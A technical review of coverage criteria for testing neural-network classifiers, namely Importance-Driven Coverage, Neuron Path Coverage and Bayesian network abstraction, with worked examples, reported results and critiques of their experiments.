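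Adding up relevance over the whole training set favours neurons that contribute a little to every decision. With ten equally common classes, a generalist neuron that contributes 1 to every decision has an average relevance of 1, while a specialist that contributes 6 for one class and nothing for the others averages 0.6. The generalist ranks higher, although the specialist may determine every decision about its class. Positive and negative contributions also cancel. And because relevance adds up to the class score, an image with a score of 20 adds ten times as much to the totals as one with a score of 2, so images with high scores dominate the ranking. Gerasimou and colleagues mention normalised relevance as an alternative, but their experiments use plain totals.

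The DeepImportance paper calls the selected neurons high-risk and argues that they need the most thorough testing. This is plausible, since an error in a neuron that affects many decisions can make many of them wrong. But the LeNet networks in the paper's experiments classify over 98 percent of test images correctly, so the neurons with the highest total importance are mostly those that contribute to correct answers. Failures may involve neurons that seldom matter, just as bugs in ordinary software can survive in code that seldom runs.

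For the clustering, DeepImportance uses k-means, an algorithm that divides numbers into k groups so that they lie as close as possible to the mean of their group, its centroid. To choose k, it tries several values and compares their silhouette scores. For each activation, let p be its average distance to the others in its cluster and q its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

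silhouette = (q − p) / (the larger of p and q)

A value near 1 means that the activation is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Suppose a neuron's activations on four images are 0, 0.2, 3.0 and 3.2. With the clusters {0, 0.2} and {3.0, 3.2}, the activation 0 has p = 0.2 and q = 3.1, so its silhouette is 2.9/3.1 = 0.94, and the average over all four is 0.93. Splitting 0 and 0.2 into separate clusters would reduce the average to 0.47, because an activation alone in its cluster scores zero by convention. The method would therefore use two clusters.

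Clusters follow the data more closely than the equal sections of k-multisection coverage. Gerasimou and colleagues argue that the clusters correspond to semantically different features, but they do not examine what the images in a cluster have in common in their experiments. The silhouette requires at least two clusters, so the method splits a neuron's activations even if they form a single group.

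The score is called Importance-Driven Coverage, or IDC:

IDC = (combinations that at least one test exercises) / (all combinations)

A test covers the combination of clusters whose centroids are nearest to its activations. If one neuron has two clusters (low and high) and another has three (low, medium and high), there are 2 × 3 = 6 targets. A test suite that produces low-low, low-high and high-low covers three of them and scores 50 percent.

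Using combinations of clusters as targets largely fixes the flaw in neuron coverage illustrated by the network with two hidden neurons. That network outputs "yes" if its two activations add up to more than 1.5. If each neuron has one cluster around 0 and another around 1, there are four targets, and the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover only two of them. Full coverage requires a test in which both neurons are high. That still does not guarantee a "yes", because (0.6, 0.6) is nearest to the high clusters but adds up to only 1.2.

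The number of targets multiplies with every added neuron. LeNet-5 has 84 neurons in its penultimate layer, and Gerasimou and colleagues calculate that two clusters for each would give about 1.9 × 10^25 combinations. Each test exercises exactly one combination, so full coverage would take at least as many tests. They report 64 to 486 combinations with six neurons and 4,096 to 69,984 with twelve. The 10,000 test images of MNIST could cover at most 14 percent of 69,984 combinations. The method therefore has to discard most neurons to remain usable, whether or not they matter. With six neurons selected, it ignores the other 78 in LeNet-5's penultimate layer.

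Some of the remaining combinations may also be unreachable, as many on/off patterns of ReLUs are, but they still count in the denominator. When a combination is missing, the tester knows which activation levels it requires, but not what kind of image, if any, would produce them.

### Do the selected neurons matter?

Gerasimou and colleagues used five networks. Three were LeNets trained on MNIST, and one was a 20-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 77.7 percent accuracy. The fifth, Nvidia's Dave-2, steers a car by predicting the angle of the steering wheel from images taken by a camera behind the windshield.

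To check the selection, they used LRP to find the most relevant pixels in each test image, altered up to 10 percent of all pixels, and measured how far the selected neurons' activations moved. They did the same for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the average distance between the activations before and after the alteration.

| Network | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Ratio |
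|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 4.0 |
| LeNet-4 | 1.09 | 4.79 | 4.4 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.93 | 4.18 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 47.22 | 112.03 | 2.4 |
| Dave-2 | 1.16 | 2.83 | 2.4 |

The selected neurons' activations changed two to four times as much, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment used LRP to choose both the pixels and the neurons, so it mainly shows that LRP's results for different layers are consistent with each other. Relevance is proportional to activation, so the selection also favours highly active neurons, whose activations can fall further when the image changes. Gerasimou and colleagues compared raw distances, which do not correct for this. A more direct check would be to set the selected neurons to zero, known as masking, and see whether the network's answer changes.

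### Noise on relevant and random pixels

A second experiment tested whether IDC rewards variety that matters to the network. Gerasimou and colleagues made two noisy copies of each test set, one with noise on the 2 percent of pixels that LRP rated most relevant, and one with noise on the same number of random pixels. For MNIST that meant 15 pixels per image. They added each copy to the original test set and calculated IDC. These are the results for m = 6, averaged over five runs:

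| Network | Original set | With noise on random pixels | With noise on relevant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Noise on relevant pixels gave the higher score for every network, but the differences are small. LeNet-4's scores differ by 1.6 points, while each has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 64 to 486 targets, 1.6 points is one to eight extra combinations. The consistent direction across networks is better evidence than any single difference. If the two kinds of noise were equivalent and the networks independent, all five would score higher with noise on relevant pixels only about 3 percent of the time.

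In contrast, the older criteria mostly scored higher with noise on random pixels, except on LeNet-1. IDC therefore does respond more to the pixels that LRP identifies as relevant, but this does not show that it responds to meaningful variety. Gerasimou and colleagues call the set with noise on relevant pixels semantically diverse, but a handwritten 7 with 15 noisy pixels is still the same 7. Yuan and colleagues ran a stricter test of variety, which compared 10,000 different photographs with noisy copies of 100, but they did not include IDC.

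### The effect of m and the layer

The settings affect the score far more than the type of noise does. LeNet-4's score on the original MNIST test set falls from 58.8 percent at m = 6 to 26.9 percent at m = 8 and 13.5 percent at m = 10. Gerasimou and colleagues present this as an advantage, since engineers can choose a larger m for a safety-critical system and a smaller one when they can't run as many tests. But they give no rule for choosing m and leave an automatic method to future work. LeNet-1's penultimate layer has only 12 units, so m = 12 selects all of them regardless of relevance.

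The choice of layer has a similar effect. With m = 4, LeNet-4 scored 33.9 percent in its first convolutional layer, 81.6 percent in the second and 86.0 percent in the fully connected layer that follows. Adding images with noise on relevant pixels raised these scores by 2.0, 2.4 and 4.0 points. Gerasimou and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that deeper layers extract more meaningful features, so they recommend the penultimate layer. But a higher score only shows that the same images cover a larger share of the combinations in that layer. It could also reflect how many clusters the neurons have and how strongly their activations depend on each other.

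### Adversarial inputs

Gerasimou and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the MNIST test set and compared the result with that of adding the same number of noisy images, which the networks classified with 97.4 percent accuracy. Both enlarged test sets were the same size, which avoids the mistake that Chen and colleagues found in earlier experiments. The table gives the results for LeNet-4, with m = 6 for IDC. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in one step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps. JSMA alters a few influential pixels, and the attack by Carlini and Wagner searches for a very small change that makes the network misclassify the image.

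| Test set | IDC | k-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise (distance version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 69.2% | 12.3% | 61.5% |
| With noisy images | 62.0% | 72.6% | 12.3% | 67.0% |
| With FGSM | 65.6% | 79.4% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| With BIM | 66.5% | 74.2% | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| With JSMA | 64.7% | 76.8% | 20.8% | 88.8% |
| With Carlini and Wagner | 62.8% | 70.5% | 12.3% | 60.1% |

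IDC is the only criterion in the table that had a higher score for every attack than for the noisy images. For FGSM and BIM, though, strong activation coverage and surprise rose much more than IDC. IDC's advantage is clearest for the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which did not raise strong activation coverage, but IDC's score for that attack was only 0.8 points higher than its score for the noisy images.

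Even that ordering depends on the noise. In the pixel experiment, noise on random pixels gave LeNet-4 a score of 64.2 percent, higher than the 62.8 percent for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The surprise figures also need caution, because the score for the last attack is lower than the score for the original set. Adding inputs to a test set cannot reduce the number of sections it covers, so these figures cannot all describe the same test set with inputs added.

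Gerasimou and colleagues conclude from these results that IDC is effective at detecting misbehaviour and correlates positively with existing criteria. The correlation is weak evidence of IDC's value, because those criteria did poorly in later correlation studies. IDC's response to adversarial examples also does not show that it can identify a test suite that exposes more ordinary errors, and none of the experiments measured this directly.

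### Attempts to use IDC again

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measures how well a test suite finds faults by grouping similar misclassified images and counting each group as one fault. It argues that counting every wrong answer is misleading, because many have the same cause. For example, LeNet-5 misclassified more than 9,000 MNIST images in training and testing, and these formed 85 groups. To check that the images in a group shared a cause, the researchers retrained networks on part of the group and tested them on the rest. They wanted to include IDC in their comparison, but its code failed on LeNet and on a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, and contacting its developers did not solve the problem.

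*DeepKnowledge* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2024) reports new scores, but the overlap in authors means this was not an independent check. At m = 6, the MNIST test set gave LeNet-4 an IDC of 3.12 percent, compared with 58.8 percent in 2020. A quarter of the test set gave the same score, so the other 7,500 images added no coverage.

The figure matches two combinations out of 64, and the score of 12.5 percent at m = 4 matches two out of 16. If that is how the scores arose, 10,000 handwritten digits produced only two patterns in the selected neurons, fewer than there are digit classes. The 2020 score implies at least 37 patterns for the same kind of network and the same test images. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, though the networks came from separate training runs, and the selected neurons or their clusters may have differed. A criterion whose scores vary this much would be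 hard to use as safety evidence.

Missaoui and colleagues also built a criterion that keeps IDC's combinations but selects neurons that respond to similar features in the training data and in an unfamiliar dataset, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on digits. This criterion had the same problem with combinations as IDC. ResNet-18's coverage on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.69 percent with 14 neurons to 0.62 percent with 73.

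Neither score can be a share of all possible combinations. Fourteen neurons with at least two clusters each have at least 16,384 combinations, and 10,000 test images can cover at most 61 percent of them. Missaoui and colleagues report 86 to 104 combinations for those 14 neurons, so their program must have counted a much smaller set than their formula defines. Comparing such scores requires the list of targets as well as the percentages.

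Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, excluded IDC from a study of language models because LRP needs the network's weights and, in their view, works only for discriminative models, which predict a label or value for a given input. Needing the weights is an obstacle for outside testers, though not for a network's developers. The second objection is more debatable, since LRP can start from any numerical output, including a language model's score for the next word, if someone supplies suitable rules for the model's layers.

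Xie and colleagues avoided the software problem by writing their own version of IDC. They applied it to 12 neurons in the penultimate layer and compared it with a criterion that follows the relevant neurons through successive layers.

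## Neuron Path Coverage: recovering decision paths through a network

The poor results of neuron coverage and its variants prompted Xie and colleagues to develop Neuron Path Coverage (NPC), which attempts to build something like a control-flow graph for a neural network. A control-flow graph maps the routes that execution can take through a program, and path coverage uses those routes as test targets. IDC, the DeepImportance score, uses the most relevant neurons of a single layer, whereas NPC uses the most relevant neurons in every layer, which together form a critical decision path. Xie and colleagues extract one path for each training image, group similar paths, and measure how closely the paths of test images match the groups.

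### Earlier searches for critical paths

Interpretability researchers had already looked for the parts of a network that produce a particular decision. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues attached a gate to each channel of VGG-16. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. A gate is a number that multiplies the channel's output, so a gate of zero switches the channel off. For each image, they adjusted the gates in 30 steps, pushing as many as possible towards zero while keeping the network's prediction the same. About 13.5 percent of the channels stayed on. Switching off only the top 1 percent of these critical channels in the full network reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by 33.84 percentage points.

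*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) borrows from path profiling, in which a compiler records the sequences of code that run most often. To find the path for an image, the method starts at the output neuron for the predicted class and keeps the smallest set of inputs that together contribute more than a fixed share of that neuron's value. It repeats this for each neuron kept, back to the first layer. It then merges the paths of all correctly classified training images in a class into one path for the class.

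Qiu and colleagues compare two paths by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In LeNet, the average similarity between the paths of different digit classes was about 0.5. The similarity was 0.6 between 5 and 8, which look alike, and about 0.35 between 1 and the other digits.

NPC shares a contribution threshold, merged paths and Jaccard similarity with Qiu and colleagues' method, but uses them to score test suites. Its paths leave out the connections between neurons, which Qiu and colleagues record, and list only the neurons for each layer.

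### The path of one image

Xie and colleagues run layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on an image, which divides the score of the predicted class among the neurons of each layer. They then go through each layer in order of relevance, starting with the largest, and select neurons until

sum of the selected neurons' relevance > α × class score

Only neurons with positive relevance qualify. Suppose the class score is 10 and a layer has five neurons with relevances 5, 3, 1.5, 1 and −0.5. With α = 0.7, the sum must exceed 7, so the first two neurons suffice. With α = 0.9, the path includes three neurons, and with α = 1 it includes four.

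The width of a path is the average share of neurons selected per layer. Xie and colleagues want paths wide enough to include the neurons that matter, but narrow enough to differ from one decision to the next. If α is so high that every path contains the whole network, all the paths are identical.

Selecting neurons separately for each image avoids two problems with IDC's ranking by total relevance. A specialist neuron can appear in the paths of its class even if its total relevance is low. Images with high scores also do not dominate the selection, because α is a share of each image's own score.

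Every neuron in a network takes part in every computation, so the tester's choice of the threshold α determines which neurons belong to the path. A path in a program needs no such threshold because each statement either runs or does not.

### From paths to a decision graph

Tens of thousands of training images produce as many paths, so Xie and colleagues condense the paths. They first sort the training images by the class that the network predicts. Within each class, they write every path as a binary string, with a one for each neuron on the path, and use k-means to divide the strings into k clusters. They use several clusters per class because a network may recognise yellow cats and brown cats, for example, somewhat differently.

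They then merge each cluster into a single abstract path. The weight of a neuron is the share of the cluster's paths that contain it, and the abstract path keeps the neurons whose weight exceeds a threshold β. Take a cluster of four paths that contain these neurons in one layer:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}

Neuron 2 has a weight of 1, neurons 1 and 3 have 0.75, and neurons 4 and 5 have 0.25. With β = 0.7, the abstract path in this layer is {1, 2, 3}, and with β = 0.8 it is {2}.

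The decision graph is the collection of all abstract paths. With ten classes and four clusters per class, it contains 40 paths. Despite its name, it is a list of neuron sets sorted by class, with no edges or branching points.

Some clusters seem to correspond to visible features. In the MNIST examples that Xie and colleagues show, one cluster of 4s contains digits that look like 9s, and one cluster of 5s contains slightly tilted digits. Their numerical evidence is weaker. On the MNIST network, the average similarity of two paths was 0.628 within a class and 0.708 within a cluster, but k-means would produce tighter groups from almost any data. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, clustering did not increase similarity, which was 0.549 within a class and 0.546 within a cluster.

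### Two coverage criteria

Structure-based Neuron Path Coverage (SNPC) looks only at which neurons are on the path. The tester extracts the path of a test image and compares it, layer by layer, with every abstract path of the predicted class. If the image's path contains neurons {1, 2, 3} in some layer and the abstract path contains {2, 3, 4}, they share two neurons out of four, so

Jaccard similarity = |{2, 3}| / |{1, 2, 3, 4}| = 2/4 = 0.5

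The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets. With m = 200, a similarity of 0.5 falls in bucket 100. Each test target is one bucket for one layer of one abstract path, and

SNPC = (buckets that at least one test hits) / (n × k × L × m)

where n is the number of classes, k the number of clusters per class and L the number of layers. Ten classes, four clusters, five layers and 200 buckets give 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 targets. These are roughly the settings that Xie and colleagues use for their five-layer MNIST network.

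Each image is compared with four abstract paths in each of five layers, so it hits at most 20 targets. Full coverage would take at least 2,000 images, and 100 images could cover at most 5 percent of the targets.

Many of the buckets are also unreachable. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity is a fraction with a denominator of at most ten, and only 32 distinct fractions of this kind are greater than 0 and at most 1. A test suite can therefore hit at most 32 of that layer's 200 buckets for a given abstract path. As the formula is written, a similarity of exactly zero falls in no bucket, so a path that shares no neurons with the abstract path in a layer adds no coverage there, even though it is the most novel case possible.

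Activation-based Neuron Path Coverage (ANPC) takes account of how active the neurons on the path are. For each cluster of the predicted class, the tester finds the training image whose path is most similar to that of the test image. The tester then measures the distance between the two images' activations, using only the neurons on the abstract path. If a layer of the abstract path has two neurons, with activations (1.2, 0.5) for the test image and (0.9, 0.9) for the training image, the differences are 0.3 and −0.4 and the straight-line distance is

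√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

Xie and colleagues divide the distances from 0 to an upper limit of 2 into 200 buckets and calculate the score the same way as for SNPC. They compare SNPC to a program's control flow and ANPC to its data flow, the values that pass along a route. ANPC is similar to surprise adequacy and has the same weakness, an arbitrary upper limit.

### Masking as a check on the paths

To test whether the paths matter to the network's decisions, Xie and colleagues masked the neurons on each image's path, setting their outputs to zero, and counted how often the predicted class changed. They then did the same for all the other neurons. They also ranked the neurons on the path by relevance, divided them into fifths and masked one fifth at a time.

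They used five networks. SADL-1 and SADL-2 are small convolutional networks, SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos, and the ImageNet network distinguishes only ten of the 1,000 classes. The table shows results at the α they chose for each network. The last three columns give the share of predictions that changed.

| Network and data | α | Width of path | Path masked | Rest masked | Top fifth of path masked |
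|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 0.8 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.13% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.13% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.94% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 99.96% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.22% |

Masking the path changed nearly every prediction. General damage to the network would not alone explain a rate of 100 percent. If the ten classes were equally common, a network that gave every image the same label would still match about a tenth of its earlier predictions. The masked neurons seem to carry evidence specific to the predicted class. This is partly because of how Xie and colleagues selected them, since masking neurons in the last hidden layer that supply more than 70 percent of the class score is bound to reduce it sharply.

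Masking all the other neurons, 87 percent of those in SADL-1, changed few predictions. But many neurons in a ReLU network are already off for any given image, so setting them to zero has no effect. Xie and colleagues did not mask an equal number of randomly chosen active neurons. That test would show how much of the effect comes from the neurons' relevance and how much from the number removed.

The test with fifths partly makes up for this, because the five groups are the same size. In all five networks, the share of changed predictions fell steadily from the most relevant fifth to the least relevant. For AlexNet, it fell from 99.96 to 15.95 percent. Relevance therefore ranks the neurons on a path in a meaningful order, but the more relevant neurons are probably also more active, so removing them would be more disruptive anyway.

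The results for SADL-2 are harder to interpret. Masking the top fifth of its path changed only 9.13 percent of predictions, and the changes from masking each fifth separately add up to just 23 percent, yet masking the whole path changed every prediction. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on its paths are important. An equally possible explanation is that the network has spare capacity and the remaining neurons can make up for the loss of any one group, in which case few of the neurons are critical individually.

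The ImageNet network has a different problem. At α = 0.7, its paths include 41.1 percent of the neurons, yet masking the rest changed 12.5 percent of predictions. Raising α to 0.9 expanded the paths to 65.9 percent of the neurons but did not solve the problem. The share of changed predictions fell to 0.2 percent only at α = 1, when the average path contained 98.8 percent of the network. This was the largest and most realistic of the five tasks, and the method did not find a small set of neurons that accounts for the network's decisions on it.

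Masking has a more general weakness as a check. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show that a small set of neurons can reproduce a network's output without having played any part in the original computation. Removing some neurons changes the inputs to the next layer, which can switch on neurons that were off before masking. To demonstrate this, they wrote an algorithm to search for such sets in VGG-16. About 69 percent of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive, compared with about 8 percent for the gates that Wang and colleagues used.

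Khakzar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the output rather than by whether the output survives when the others are removed. LRP meets this condition for a single image, because an inactive neuron has zero relevance and cannot be on the path. An abstract path may not meet it, because it uses the same neurons for every image in a cluster, and some of those neurons may be inactive for a particular image until masking activates them.

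Abstract paths nevertheless passed the masking test about as well as individual ones. With seven clusters per class and β = 0.9, SADL-2's abstract paths contained 5.4 percent of its neurons. Masking them changed 98.2 percent of predictions, while masking the remaining neurons changed 1.6 percent. However, a strict threshold can drop many neurons that the predictions depend on, as it did for AlexNet with one cluster per class and β = 0.9. Masking AlexNet's abstract paths changed only 50.9 percent of predictions, and masking the remaining neurons changed 37.6 percent.

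Xie and colleagues used these same masking results to choose α, β and k, looking for narrow paths with a large effect. The table's figures are therefore not an independent test of those settings, although Xie and colleagues report similar trends on test images.

### How different are the paths of different classes?

If paths represent distinct ways of reaching a decision, images from different classes should have different paths. At the chosen settings, pairs of paths from the same class had an average similarity of 0.63 for SADL-1, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different classes. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the figures were 0.55 and 0.32.

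Two random sets that each contain a share p of the neurons have a Jaccard similarity of about p/(2 − p). For SADL-1, with p = 0.128, that is about 0.07. The paths of different digits overlap far more than this, so many of the same neurons evidently serve several classes. For the ImageNet network, with p = 0.411, chance alone would give about 0.26, which accounts for most of the similarity between classes. The paths do differ between classes in both networks, but they share neurons and are not separate like the two branches of an if-statement.

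### Errors and adversarial inputs

Xie and colleagues next tested whether the criteria respond to failures. They replaced 1 to 10 percent of a set of 1,000 test images with either images that the network misclassified or adversarial examples made by the PGD attack. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

SNPC and ANPC rose more steadily with the number of failures than the other criteria did. IDC was less steady for misclassified images on AlexNet, and for adversarial examples on SADL-2, AlexNet and the ImageNet network. K-multisection coverage generally rose with misclassified images but fell with adversarial examples on three networks.

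The comparison shows whether each criterion rose or fell, but not by how much, because Xie and colleagues divided each criterion's changes by the difference between its own largest and smallest change. A criterion that rose by a hundredth of a point would look the same on their graphs as one that rose by ten points.

The way the criteria work suggests why failures raise the score. When a network labels a dog as a cat, the tester compares the dog's path with the abstract paths for cats. If the match is unusually poor, the similarity falls in a bucket that ordinary cats have not covered. Xie and colleagues call this unknown logic. In what they call incorrect logic, the dog follows a normal cat path, so the similarity is high and the test probably lands in buckets that real cats have already covered. The criteria are therefore better at finding unusual decisions than wrong decisions that follow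 normal paths.

Worthless inputs can also produce unusual decisions. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPC paths to flag anomalous inputs. From the NPC paths of each class, they drew 21 chains with one neuron per layer and learned what activations the training images produce along each chain. When set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, the detector caught every image of uniform random noise on all five of their networks, but only 41 percent of PGD examples for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 17 percent of Carlini-Wagner examples for a ResNet on SVHN.

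Like this detector, ANPC relies on activations along the paths, although the detector does not calculate coverage. ANPC may reward noise more readily than subtle adversarial examples, unless the upper limit on distance excludes the noise. Xie and colleagues did not add noisy or harmlessly altered images to their test suites, so their results do not show whether this happens. The rise with ordinary misclassified photographs is better evidence, because those images were unaltered.

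### Output diversity

A test suite should make the network predict a variety of classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues proposed measuring this with output impartiality, which is highest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes and zero when they all fall in one class. Xie and colleagues used that group's tool to generate 48 to 171 test suites per network by altering suites of 100 or 500 images, then measured how output impartiality correlated with coverage. They left out the ImageNet network because it assigned all its adversarial examples to one class.

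| Network | IDC, 100 images | ANPC, 100 | SNPC, 100 | IDC, 500 images | ANPC, 500 | SNPC, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | −0.360 | −0.244 | 0.723 | −0.707 | 0.340 | 0.870 |
| SADL-2 | 0.587 | 0.482 | 0.789 | 0.473 | 0.584 | 0.817 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.052 | 0.012 | −0.055 | 0.210 | 0.141 | 0.821 |
| AlexNet | 0.912 | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.974 |
| Average of the four | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

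SNPC has the highest correlation in every row except VGG-16 with 100 images, where the correlations for all three criteria are close to zero. Xie and colleagues explain that some small suites produced mostly one predicted class but still contained varied paths. They report averages of 0.601 and 0.893 for ANPC, but the figures for the four networks average only 0.30 and 0.49. With 100 images, ANPC did no better than IDC.

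SNPC's formula almost guarantees its high correlation, which makes the result less impressive. A test can hit only the buckets of its own predicted class. With ten classes, a suite whose predictions all fall in one class can reach at most a tenth of the targets, and each further class makes another tenth available. IDC does not divide its targets by class. A tester can check whether the predictions are varied by counting the predicted labels, without extracting any paths.

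### Running cost

Scoring 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on VGG-16 took 91 seconds with SNPC and 136 seconds with ANPC, compared with 3 seconds for IDC and 2 for neuron coverage. Xie and colleagues consider this acceptable, but their timings don't include extracting a path for every training image beforehand, which they point out has to be done only once.

Estimates of the preparation time for VGG-16 differ by a factor of almost 270. Zhao and colleagues report that extracting one NPC path took 9.43 seconds for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They put the time for all 50,000 training images at 471,500 seconds, or about five and a half days, and for a 44-layer ResNet at almost 19 days. These totals are exactly 50,000 times the figure for one image. Xie and colleagues extracted 1,000 paths from their VGG-16 in 35 seconds, a rate at which the whole training set would take about half an hour. Different hardware or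 processing many images at once might explain part of the difference. The preparation time matters because the tester has to extract all the paths again after every retraining.

Xie and colleagues also limit NPC to classifiers because, they say, LRP does not support networks that predict a number. Gerasimou and colleagues, however, had applied LRP to a network that predicts a steering angle. The greater obstacle is that NPC sorts its paths by predicted class, and a steering angle has no classes. Ren and colleagues left NPC out of their study of language models for the same reasons they left out IDC. Even with a suitable form of LRP, a model that chooses among 50,000 possible next words would have 50,000 classes. With four clusters, 32 layers and 200 buckets, NPC would have 1.28 billion targets.

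### How far the comparison with programs holds

Unlike path coverage for programs, which targets the paths themselves, SNPC targets degrees of similarity to a known path, so very different paths can cover the same target. The paths {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} both have a similarity of 0.5 to the abstract path {2, 3, 4}, although they share only neuron 3. Once a test has covered one of them, the other adds no coverage unless their similarities differ at another layer or for another abstract path. IDC targets particular combinations of activation levels, so it would distinguish such cases within its one layer if it had selected the neurons involved.

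Trivial differences can also count as new coverage. If an image's path and an abstract path together contain 200 neurons in some layer, sharing 101 of them instead of 100 raises the similarity from 0.5 to 0.505 and moves it into the next bucket. The SNPC formula counts these buckets, although Guo and colleagues describe it in their survey as the share of unique decision paths that a test suite exercises, which would be close to path coverage. A criterion closer to the original idea would make each abstract path a single target and count it as covered when a test's path is closer to it than to any other abstract path. That would give 40 targets instead of 40,000, and an ordinary test set would probably cover them all quickly.

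The decision graph also differs from a control-flow graph because Xie and colleagues derive it from the training images rather than from code. A control-flow graph includes branches that no input has ever reached, but the decision graph leaves out any route that no training image took. Such a route can show up only as a poor match with the routes in the graph. The routes in the graph are not all correct, because the method sorts images by predicted class. For example, a training image of a dog that the network classified as a cat helps to define the paths for cats.

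As with a missing combination in IDC, the tester cannot know what kind of image would hit an uncovered SNPC target. The target might be a similarity between 0.305 and 0.31 in the fourth layer of the third cluster for cats. The tester can look at the training images in that cluster and perhaps see what they have in common, but cannot tell what a new photograph would have to show for its similarity to fall in that range.

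## Bayesian network abstraction: testing hidden features and their dependencies

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that summarises each layer in a few numbers, called hidden features, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. A Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probability tables, then records how the features of one layer depend on those of the layer before. The test targets are these intervals and dependencies, whereas IDC and NPC select individual neurons by their relevance to a decision. Unlike IDC and NPC, the method also includes a way to construct inputs for targets that the tests have missed.

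### Extracting hidden features

The tester runs the training images through the network and collects the values of a layer's neurons before the ReLU step. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these values vary most, and an image's position along that direction is its first hidden feature. The second feature is its position along the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variation, and so on. If two neurons always rise and fall together, one feature can replace both. Berthier and colleagues also tried independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. With either technique, a feature is a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus a constant.

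They argue that features are the smallest units with a meaning in a neural network, whereas single neurons have no clear meaning. But PCA selects the features that vary most, and these need not be meaningful or influence the answer. For example, the earlier network with two hidden neurons outputs "yes" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. If its training inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often, the first PCA feature is the difference h1 − h2, which has three times the variance of the sum. A tester who kept only that feature could not distinguish (1, 1), which gives a "yes", from (0.5, 0.5), which does not, because the difference is zero for both.

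Keeping a second feature would solve the problem here, but a tester has to discard most directions in a layer with thousands of neurons. Berthier and colleagues did not test whether people can recognise what any of their features represent.

### Choosing the intervals

The tester can divide a feature's training range into k intervals of equal width, or into k intervals that contain equal numbers of training images. The boundaries can also be placed where training values become rare. The tester can then add an open-ended interval below the training range and another above it, similar to the regions in boundary coverage.

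These choices can determine the score. With four equally filled intervals, a large test set that resembles the training data will almost certainly hit them all and score 100 percent. Adding the two open-ended intervals lowers its score to four out of six, or 67 percent, if all its values stay within the training range. With ten inner intervals instead of four, the score would be ten out of twelve, or 83 percent.

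The intervals also affect what the Bayesian network can detect. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023), a doctoral thesis, compared the probabilities that Bayesian networks assign to ordinary and adversarial images. The type and number of intervals influenced how clearly the two sets of probabilities differed, but the method of extracting features had no noticeable effect.

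### A Bayesian network with two nodes

Each feature becomes a node in the Bayesian network. Take one feature A in the first layer and one feature B in the second, each with a low and a high interval, and a dataset of 100 images. A is low for 60 images and high for 40, so its table contains the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The table for B gives the probability of each interval for a given value of A:

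| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| A low (60 images) | 0.9 (54 images) | 0.1 (6 images) |
| A high (40 images) | 0 (no images) | 1.0 (40 images) |

Multiplying the probabilities along the link gives the probability of a combination. An image with A low and B high has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. An image with A high and B low has a probability of zero. Berthier and colleagues propose flagging such inputs as outliers when the neural network is in use.

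Each feature's table has a row for every combination of feature intervals in the previous layer. Three features with five intervals each have 5³ = 125 combinations, so the table for one feature in the next layer has 125 × 5 = 625 entries. With five features per layer, the table has 15,625 entries. The tester therefore has to keep the number of features and intervals small.

Berthier and colleagues link every feature to all the features in the previous layer, based only on the order of the layers. They do not check whether one feature affects another. The tables also leave out the directions that PCA discarded, although the neural network uses them to compute the next layer.

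### Scoring intervals and dependencies

To score a test suite, the tester keeps the features, intervals and links but recalculates the probabilities from the suite. A small number ε sets the minimum probability for a target to count as covered. The first score is

feature coverage = average over all features of (intervals with probability of at least ε) / (all intervals of that feature)

The second score looks at the tables for features after the first layer:

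dependence coverage = average over these features of (covered table entries) / (all table entries)

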